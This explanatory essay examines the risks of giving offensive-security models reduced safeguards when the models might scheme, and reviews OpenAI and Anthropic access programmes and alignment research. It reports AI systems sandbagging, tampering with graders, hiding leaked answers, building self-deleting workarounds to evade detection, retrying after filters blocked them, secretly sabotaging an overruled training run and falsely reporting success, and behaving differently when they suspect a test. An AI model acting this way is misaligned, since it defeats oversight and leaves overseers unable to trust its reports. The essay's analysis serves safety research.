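# Risks of giving broad offensive security permissions to an AI model capable of scheming

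## What cyber access for defenders permits

Cyber-permissive access is access to an AI model that refuses fewer security requests, or runs with fewer filters, than the publicly available version. During 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic built programmes that give this access to people who defend computer systems professionally, after verifying their identities. The companies designed the programmes mainly to stop criminals from posing as defenders to obtain a capable attack tool. The model itself poses a different danger if it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that developers or users do not share while appearing to comply. A scheming model would hold the same permissions as the honest customer who applied for them.

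### The same skills on both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working way of using the flaw. Defenders look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, and they often write exploits too, to confirm that a flaw matters and later to test the fix. Attackers do the same work, but use the flaw instead of fixing it. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the whole field "inherently dual use". *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The wording of that request doesn't show whether the user plans to patch the code or is looking for a way into someone else's system.

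A developer that cannot see users' intent has to block requests based on their content, so it also blocks defenders. OpenAI concedes that its restrictions have caused "friction for good-faith work". *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Infosecurity Magazine) quoted Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, who pointed to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose staff could not use frontier models while responding to a break-in.

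These models mostly work as agents, carrying out many steps on their own with tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent checking a web application might spend several hours reading the code, running a copy of the application, sending it malformed input and reporting what breaks, all without further instruction. Before it acts, it writes out its reasoning, which is called its chain of thought. It might write, for example, that a server looks like a disposable test machine and that crashing it would do no harm. A supervisor can learn a lot from this reasoning, though it may omit or misstate part of what led to the action.

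Security staff practise on artificial targets, and developers test agents on the same ones. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the player proves they have broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of data, such as a string of characters in a file on a deliberately weak server. A cyber range is a simulation of a whole computer network. One such simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. OpenAI reports that its model GPT‑5.6 Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for the earlier GPT‑5.5. Exercises like these normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. A simple example is a virtual machine with no internet connection, where an analyst can open a suspicious file and any malware in it should be unable to spread.

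### Three kinds of latitude

Permission to use a model for offensive security work can mean that the model refuses fewer requests, that the filters around it are removed, or that it can act on real systems. Different people grant these permissions, and each goes wrong in a different way.

A model declines some requests because its developer trained it to, and the developer can train another version to decline fewer. Cyber classifiers are separate filters that detect and block dangerous cyber activity, and the developer can loosen or remove them for chosen customers without changing the model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a demonstration exploit for a flaw that was already public. In the default service, either a filter flagged the chat or the model itself declined and offered safer help. Access to real tools, networks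 and credentials is separate from both training and classifiers. Someone grants it by connecting the agent to a working network, giving it a password, or letting it run commands without asking first.

Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester, a specialist paid to break into its systems and report how, who takes on jobs that colleagues would turn down. If the tester works at a desk with no connection to the bank, the worst they can produce is a dangerous document, and the harm depends on who reads it. If no supervisor reviews the work, the tester's own judgement becomes the last check on bad requests and mistakes. If the tester also has a badge and an administrator's password, a bad decision changes live systems before anyone has read about it, and the effects may reach the bank's suppliers or strangers. A tester with all of this could do great damage even if the bank had passed every background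 check.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often several OpenAI models completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining exploits together. The public GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the system-level filters removed, so on these requests the filters added little to the model's own refusals. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

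Anthropic's results look quite different. As Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage offensive operations, to check the boundaries between its access tiers. Its safeguards blocked the generally available model on the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 trials in the lowest tier for approved defenders and none in the tier above, where the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards at all. So on this test, approval for the middle tier was as good as switching the safeguards off. (The two results do not rank the companies. OpenAI counted answers to requests, while Anthropic counted whole operations.)

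Neither experiment deals with the agent's tools and passwords, which are largely up to the customer. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in a sandbox, away from production systems and the open internet, and to define which systems, accounts and actions an authorised task covers. It is also "strongly encouraging" users of its coding agent, Codex, to switch from full-access mode to one in which actions needing elevated permissions are reviewed before they run. Goller welcomed the advice but added that "enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". That seems right, and it means a developer can approve a customer without knowing much about what the agent will be able to access.

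### The programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as an "identity and trust-based framework" that would reduce obstacles for verified users. It still prohibited data theft, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In April, OpenAI added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* that the model refused legitimate security work less often and added the ability to analyse compiled software without its source code. Only users who passed the highest level of verification could use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

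GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5 and described it as "primarily trained to be more permissive". In the demonstration, ordinary GPT‑5.5 gave a verified user the exploit but declined to try it on a live target. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber prepared the attack and ran it successfully against a test service. OpenAI said that its safeguards still blocked approved users from stealing credentials, hiding inside a system or attacking third parties. The restriction on attacking third parties is hard to enforce from the request alone, since an address does not show whether its owner has agreed to a test.

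In June, OpenAI widened access by letting vetted security vendors use GPT‑5.5 in services for their own customers, Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Approved organisations had previously worked mainly on systems they owned or had authority to test. In August, OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for the specialised models. It also released GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which it had trained for greater skill as well as fewer refusals. GPT‑6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rates it Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its own risk framework, Riley notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). The company was worried about misuse, so it first gave the model to a small number of approved customers, Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

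Anthropic started by restricting access. Its Project Glasswing, launched in April, gave the model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure widely used software. The group had about 40 members according to Axios and about 50 according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

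Claude Fable 5 was a first step towards that release. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Fable 5 made the model behind Mythos 5 broadly available "while blocking dual-use cyber work". The two products therefore differ in the safeguards around the model. From August, Anthropic also let customers benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. For example, a company can have its code scanned and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but it cannot prompt the model for anything else.

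On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program. The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers as of late 2026, based on OpenAI's Daybreak announcement and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work on general models without the system-level filters | Approved individuals and organisations |
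| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing on the GPT Cyber models | Approved individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
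| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, up to 25 users |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must also document its security programme, show certificates or published work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organisation attests that it runs background checks, controls outbound network traffic and uses phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage and the mass destruction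 of data.

Safety testers are a separate case. They have to run a model with its classifiers off to learn what it can do, because the classifiers would hide the abilities under test. Anthropic's CyScenarioBench comparison required such a run, and in June the company named safety testers among the groups it wanted to bring into Glasswing. This testing carries its own risks. In July, agents from OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face while, by Riley's account, pursuing an assigned task.

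### The case for wide access

Both companies argue that attackers will eventually get models like these, either from another developer or as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic presents Glasswing as a chance for defenders to find and fix flaws before that happens. OpenAI aims more broadly to get capable models to "trusted defenders everywhere", including hospitals and small maintainers, and argues that reaching them is worth some added risk. Its support for defenders has grown from $10 million in usage credits in February to the $1 billion offered on its *Daybreak* page.

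OpenAI used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined. It also reported more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could give an intruder higher privileges. GPT‑6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, and Riley writes that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them critical or high severity. Todd points out that this figure comes from a survey of some of the partners. Fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many vulnerabilities they had patched.

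Fixes are much harder to find in the public record. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it has disclosed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a September review of that ledger for the security firm VulnCheck, found that it held 2,736 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed. Of those 2,736, 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Garrity's count of fixes had risen to 217 by November. The ledger does not cover the same work as the partner survey, and partners may well have fixed many flaws in their own products that it does not show. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Defenders gain when flaws are fixed, so the case for wide access still rests more on expected benefits than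 on documented ones.

### Whom the checks examine

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, bases eligibility on the nature of an organisation's work, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the legal environment it operates in, whom it ultimately serves, and the tier it requests. OpenAI's list for Daybreak consists of identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. These conditions are sensible for vetting a person or an organisation, but none covers the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when its instructions leave it discretion or nobody is looking. A few of the requirements, especially controls on outbound traffic, would also restrain a straying agent, but the applicant vouches that they are met.

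Anthropic's reasoning about finished outputs also assumes that the threat comes from the user. It wrote in August that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it towards harm. Supplying only finished outputs is a good defence against malicious users, but it protects much less if the model itself is the source of the trouble. Mythos 5 still runs in the background with all its abilities, and a customer who sees only a patch has less chance to notice something odd. Anthropic does say that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope.

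When OpenAI expanded Daybreak, it wrote that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". To test this, OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment and surrounded it with services that were easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT‑6 Cyber. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5.2, released on 10 November, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

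This tests the model rather than the customer, which is a real change from the spring, but it is not yet a condition of access. OpenAI was opening GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to every customer in the Red tier in the same week that it published the 5.51% figure. A low rate in a test is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and nobody can assume that of a model capable of scheming.

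## What it means for a model to be capable of scheming

A model is scheming when it has an aim that its developers or users do not share and tries to hide that aim by appearing to cooperate. A model that openly refuses a task isn't scheming, because it hides nothing. A model that wrecks a server by accident isn't scheming either, if it had no aim beyond the job it was given.

A model is capable of scheming if it has the abilities that scheming requires, whether or not it is disposed to scheme. An accountant, for example, may know how to hide a payment and never do it. Anthropic separates ability from disposition in its assessments. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. The model's disposition determines whether it makes the attempt, while its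 abilities and the safeguards around it determine whether it succeeds.

A model's disposition to scheme is harder to measure than its ability to scheme, since a sufficiently able model could hide a bad disposition. Anthropic therefore puts a lot of weight on ability. A model that can't keep a secret would probably have revealed a bad disposition by now, so a clean record is some evidence that it doesn't have one.

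### The abilities Anthropic tests

Opaque reasoning means working through a problem without writing the steps where a supervisor can read them. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought is complete. It claims only that Mythos Preview loses most of the benefit of thinking step by step about a topic if it doesn't write about that topic. The model could solve much longer mathematical problems with a chain of thought than without one. Its mathematics did not suffer when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not hiding a code in the wording. Meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, helped it slightly, which suggests that some of its thinking is unconnected to the text. But that thinking has to happen almost all at once, which limits how elaborate a hidden plan could be. Anthropic admits that some kinds of misbehaviour,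 such as quietly doing a job badly, may not need much planning.

Secret keeping is the ability to act on something without mentioning it. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tell it to complete both without alerting a monitor, a second model that reviews its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model succeeded undetected roughly 4 to 5% of the time in the most realistic setting, compared with 0 to 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. With more room to think, Opus 4.6 named the side task in its reasoning on nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught it. Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the main task, which was new. But on a second test, closer to Anthropic's own software work, the two models performed about equally well. When an investigator model tried to extract a secret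 password over a long conversation, Mythos Preview protected it less well than Opus 4.6, and no model did very well.

A scheming model also has to choose when to act, which Anthropic calls careful and decisive action. Researchers told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only when it was confident it would avoid detection. On SHADE-Arena, it attempted only one task and escaped detection about 35% of the time. The same prompt backfired on the second test, where the model attempted side tasks less often but chose the wrong ones.

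Misbehaving very rarely is another way to avoid detection. A model that did something harmful once in a million sessions could pass a test of a few thousand and still do it repeatedly after release. Anthropic tested whether models can do this by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time, over 4,000 trials. With no help, Mythos Preview never took the action, usually reasoning that 1% was unlikely and so the answer must be no. When researchers prompted it to work out a strategy first, it tried to think of random numbers and kept choosing 73, 47, 7 or 42. It came near the target only when it was given a ready-made method for generating randomness, and then it took the action 0.45% of the time.

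Finally, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, and researchers read the twenty that looked most suspicious. In one, Mythos Preview did something close to sandbagging. It found the correct answers to its task without permission and used them to build a nearly perfect solution. It then submitted a worse solution, also obtained by cheating, because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Anthropic points out that the model was hiding its cheating and not its ability, but Anthropic had not seen this behavior in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

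Sandbagging could also spoil the other tests, because a scheming model would benefit from failing a test of secret keeping. Anthropic considers this unlikely because scores on the side-task tests have risen plausibly from one model to the next, and Mythos Preview would have had to fail by just the right amount without writing anything about it. But Mythos Preview also scored below Opus 4.6 on the password and rare-action tests, which Anthropic calls surprising. A training mistake also exposed the model's chain of thought to the scoring software in about 8% of episodes, which may have taught the model to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic does not know how much difference this made. It has "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would catch most of the actions it worries about, which seems about as much confidence as these tests can support.

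### What changed after April

Anthropic (2026) rated the overall alignment risk "very low" in June, when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It kept that rating in July for Claude Opus 5, writing that the covert abilities it had observed in the model did not reduce its confidence. In August, the company raised its estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating therefore rose because of conduct, not because of higher scores for secret keeping.

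The August report still holds that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which it defines as the ability to "intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" that Anthropic relies on. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of the report on the forum LessWrong, identifies this as the report's most important claim. Many of the report's other claims treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is none, which is valid only if the models are bad at hiding misconduct.

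In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the claim is probably true for now but dislikes the evidence for it, which comes from tests that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise as tests. Anthropic accepts that much of the rest of its argument would fail if the claim were false.

### Recklessness, excuses, cheating and mistakes

Agents do a lot of damage without scheming. Some of it comes from recklessness, which is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. A researcher at Anthropic once asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful. The model was trying to do what the researcher wanted, but it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. When Anthropic calls a model reckless, it generally doesn't mean to imply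 anything about the model's internal reasoning.

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to justify a course already chosen. The model that submitted a deliberately imperfect answer had also read in a comment in the test's code that a model might use the exploit it had found, and that this would be interesting to observe. It cited the comment as a reason to think the exploit might be allowed. A more neutral reader would have concluded only that the test's designers had thought of the exploit.

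Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the intended task. In two of the twenty suspicious transcripts, Mythos Preview tampered with the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. An honest mistake is acting in good faith on a false belief. Anthropic leaves honest mistakes out of its account of misalignment risk.

One episode can move from one of these to another. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. This was an honest mistake, but the model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

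### Concealment by Mythos Preview

Anthropic used two tools to examine the model's internal activity during this episode. One detects patterns that tend to accompany a particular concept, such as cheating. The other, an activation verbaliser, is a model trained to describe internal activity in words. Nothing worrying was active when Mythos Preview wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, patterns associated with cheating and privileged information became strongly active, followed by patterns associated with avoiding suspicion as the model adjusted the margin of error. The verbaliser's output included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". Verbalisers sometimes invent details, so a single phrase is weak evidence, but here the results from both tools and the model's written reasoning are consistent.

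In another session, an early version needed to edit files it lacked permission to change. It found a way around the restriction and designed the workaround to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, it wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons tidy, a reason plausible enough that a reviewer might well have accepted it. The verbaliser described the same step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

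A third session is harder to interpret. A safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then tried to get the same result in a less obvious way, and the filter blocked it again. Patterns associated with secrecy and evasion were active, but the verbaliser's output suggests that the model considered its workaround legitimate, which looks more like motivated reasoning than a cover-up.

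Anthropic found rule-breaking followed by concealment in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and none by the final version of the model. These figures include only the concealment that Anthropic noticed. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher in settings where it is more obvious to the model that a cover-up is possible. Security work, which is full of logs, permissions and hidden files, could easily be one of those settings.

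The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when the stakes are lower. Anthropic urged the outside organisations using it not to use it where such shortcuts could do hard-to-reverse damage. Anthropic also admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally. Some outside pilot users had those versions too.

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* also concludes that the examples do not suggest the model was scheming for its own purposes. The examples show that a model can break a rule, represent it internally as a violation and hide the result without any larger plan.

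### Aims of the model's own

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation that came closer to scheming in the full sense. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent in a fictional AI laboratory, which planned a training run that would weaken a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. In one run of the simulation, Gemini replaced a crucial input with zeros, so that the training finished normally but changed nothing that mattered. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved input.

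Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention in 20 runs, and the other ten models hid none in a combined 200 runs. Many of those ten blocked or altered the experiment but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, intervened openly in 13 of 20 runs. An open intervention is still disobedience, but the people in charge can reverse it.

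The researchers were looking for failures and had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output also included a suspicion that it was being tested. The experiment shows that a current model can combine an aim of its own with sabotage and a false report, but it provides much less evidence about how often this would happen in a real laboratory.

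Training could also give a model an aim that its developer does not share. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes that the model learns to do the task, but it might learn to seek high scores instead.

Pleasing a grader is not in itself scheming, since a model can do it openly, but it becomes a problem when it requires deceiving someone. Mowshowitz describes an experiment from the August risk report in which Anthropic turned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 into a habitual reward hacker. When researchers told the model they would check for hacking, it often tried to hide the hacks or override the monitor. It hacked much less when they presented one of the tasks as a test of reward hacking, often reasoning that the test called for restraint. In situations with no grader or reward,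 it still looked fairly well aligned.

### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

That experimental model behaved badly in some situations and apparently well in others, a pattern Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model, by contrast, acts like a single agent whose bad aims influence most of what it does, even if it successfully hides them. Anthropic treats the two as ends of a scale and suggests roughly measuring coherence by the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned processing inside the model.

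Anthropic regards coherent misalignment as more dangerous than narrow misalignment. A model whose bad aims are nearly always active is more likely to be pursuing them when a valuable opportunity arises, and it can combine small steps from separate sessions into something larger. It has probably also learned to hide its aims, because training would have penalised it whenever they showed. But auditors are more likely to find aims that are almost always active. A model with a narrow problem can pass nearly every audit without hiding anything, because it behaves well on nearly every input. For narrow problems, Anthropic relies more on monitoring how its own staff use the model.

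Mowshowitz doubts that a narrow trigger is much less dangerous, because the trigger could be the model's own confidence that nobody is training or testing it. A model with that trigger would behave in practice much like a coherent schemer. The objection matters for cyber-permissive access because that access creates unusual contexts. Approved customers ask models to break into systems, sometimes live ones, whereas Anthropic's staff use them heavily for coding and generating data. Months of good behaviour in internal use would be reassuring evidence against coherent scheming, but much weaker evidence against a problem that appears only during an attack.

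### Three cases

Suppose a security firm gives an agent a week to test a client's network, and the client has told it not to use a certain administrator's password. The agent gets stuck, uses the password anyway, and falsely reports that it got in through a flaw it discovered. This is deliberate concealment, but whether it is scheming depends on how narrowly one defines the agent's aims. Agent and client both want the test finished, but the client doesn't want a false report, and the agent is trying to keep the client from finding out that it is false. It seems best to call this concealment in the service of a task and to reserve "scheming" for an aim that would outlast the job, because an agent that only wanted to finish the test would have no reason to sabotage the next client.

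Suppose the agent finds a server address in the client's files, assumes the client owns the server, and attacks it, but the server belongs to a supplier. The agent lists the attack in its report with everything else it did. This was an honest mistake, however much damage it did, and one sentence telling the agent who owned the server would have prevented it. The case is less clear if the agent saw several signs that the server belonged to someone else and explained each of them away. Its belief might still be sincere, but it reached that belief through motivated reasoning, and a sentence about who owned the server might not have stopped it.

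Finally, suppose the agent does nothing wrong all week, but only because it expects to be caught. If it is waiting for a better opportunity, it is already scheming and is behaving well to hide it. If it has merely learned that it gains nothing from misconduct, it is deterred but has no plan. The logs would be identical in either case. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle hold back for many months after its release, but thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model would do so without some earlier slip. Whether or not it is scheming, the agent will behave well only as long as it expects to be caught. It would expect this less if it were better at acting covertly, if there were fewer filters, or if the customer rarely read the logs.

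### Whether "scheming" is the right word

Some of this behaviour can be explained without plotting. *When is misalignment just a bug*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares much misalignment to ordinary software bugs, and part of Anthropic's evidence supports that view. By searching the training data for key phrases and commands, its researchers traced some of Mythos Preview's aggressive habits to examples that had rewarded very similar actions. An agent can repeat an action because it was rewarded in training, without having a hidden goal. Calling such behaviour "scheming" may lead investigators to look for a motive when they should be examining the training data. However, the essay treats strategic deception as an exception to the comparison with bugs.

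The reply is that victims suffer the consequences whatever the cause. If an agent has removed its own changes from a company's records, the company can no longer reconstruct what happened, regardless of whether the agent was protecting a long-term plan or just a good score. On similar grounds, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's August report for concentrating on intentional harm in its account of misalignment. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in that summer's failures at OpenAI was incidental.

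That is right about the damage, but the choice of safeguards still depends on the cause. As Lynch and colleagues point out, a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead. Clearer instructions about which systems are off limits would help an agent that misreads its permissions, but they would do very little to stop one that understands the instructions and edits the log anyway.

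## Evaluation awareness and what a clean test record proves

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. This awareness may or may not appear in the model's chain of thought or answer. A model that behaved well only because it had spotted the test would have a clean test record but could still be dangerous inside a customer's network.

### Two suspicions with opposite effects

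A model can suspect that it is in an alignment test, a situation someone has arranged to see whether it will misbehave. It can also have simulation awareness, the belief that the systems and people it is dealing with are simulated. Either belief can occur without the other. An agent playing a capture-the-flag task usually knows that the servers are artificial but has no particular reason to think anyone is judging its honesty. An agent on a real job might know that the customer's servers are real but suspect that its developer has planted a temptation.

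An agent that suspects an alignment test has a reason to hold back, since the testers are looking for misconduct. But if it believes it is in a simulation, it may conclude that nobody can get hurt and go ahead with an attack it would otherwise have refused. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, notes that awareness can distort results in both directions.

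A pass is therefore less reassuring if the model suspected that its alignment was being tested. If it believed it was in a simulation, a failure is less alarming, but only if that belief was correct. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during a security test while describing the people involved as simulated. A model that too easily believes it is in a simulation will also believe this during real work, so its failures in simulations are a fair warning.

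### Suspicion that the model does not state

Searching a model's chain of thought for mentions of testing gives only a minimum for how often it suspects a test, because it can suspect one without writing so. To look for unstated suspicion in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its automated behavioural audit, in which another model plays the user and the environment in many invented scenarios. Researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then used the activation verbaliser to describe the model's activations just before each reply, when they often contain information about what the model will say. A grader checked these descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested.

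The model showed no sign of being aware of the test in 83.0% of its turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The other 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly did not state. Transformer reported a much higher figure, 29% of transcripts, which also appears in Anthropic's summary. The detailed results suggest that this is a share of conversations. One transcript can contain several conversations that each look complete to the model, because an audit often goes back and tries a different approach. Anthropic found no unstated awareness in 71.3% of these conversations, which leaves 28.7%. Most full transcripts contained some unstated awareness, but Anthropic thinks this may be partly because some audits ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly.

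In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a fictional criminal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the sale were real. The verbaliser's description of the same moments included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Anthropic ran the same check on 465 of its own staff's coding sessions and found unstated awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%. It warned that the rate might be higher in real work with higher stakes.

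These numbers are rough. Anthropic built a second detector by comparing the model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a test with its activity on matching prompts that did not. This detector was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. But other researchers have found similar signs in open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple detectors that used the internal activity of six such models to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, and did better than chance on all six.

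### How realistic a test can be

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried to build tests that are harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and makes up the results of every command the tested model runs. The invented details were often implausible, such as suspiciously convenient tools. The team studied the requests that Claude Code sends in real use and built a more faithful imitation of Claude Code.

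To check how realistic the simulator was, the team collected real coding sessions from the institute's staff, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulator. Because the real and simulated sessions involved the same work, a model could tell them apart only by flaws in the simulation. The team showed models one of each and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

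The team's actual alignment tests were easier to tell apart from real work. They asked models to help with AI safety research that the models might want to sabotage, and the models could still distinguish these sessions from ordinary coding, often citing the sensitivity of the task. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, in contrast to environment-driven awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation. A better simulator reduces only the environment-driven kind. However, task-driven awareness does not always make a test uninformative. If real work includes equally sensitive tasks, the model will become suspicious there too, and its behaviour in the test may still be representative.

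Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and 26.5% when it did not. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not read GPT-5's full reasoning. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but said a model might sabotage research only when highly confident it would not be caught.

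Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Models may recognise tests less often when nobody asks them to. The scores also reflect their ability only if they answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check.

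### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results on this question. In one, adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

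Anthropic tried suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview by weakening internal patterns associated with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users' harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. But suspecting a set-up may be part of how a model recognises a malicious request, in which case suppression removes a useful skill along with any pretence of good behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz discusses this explanation for a similar result on that model and thinks it should not be hard to test.

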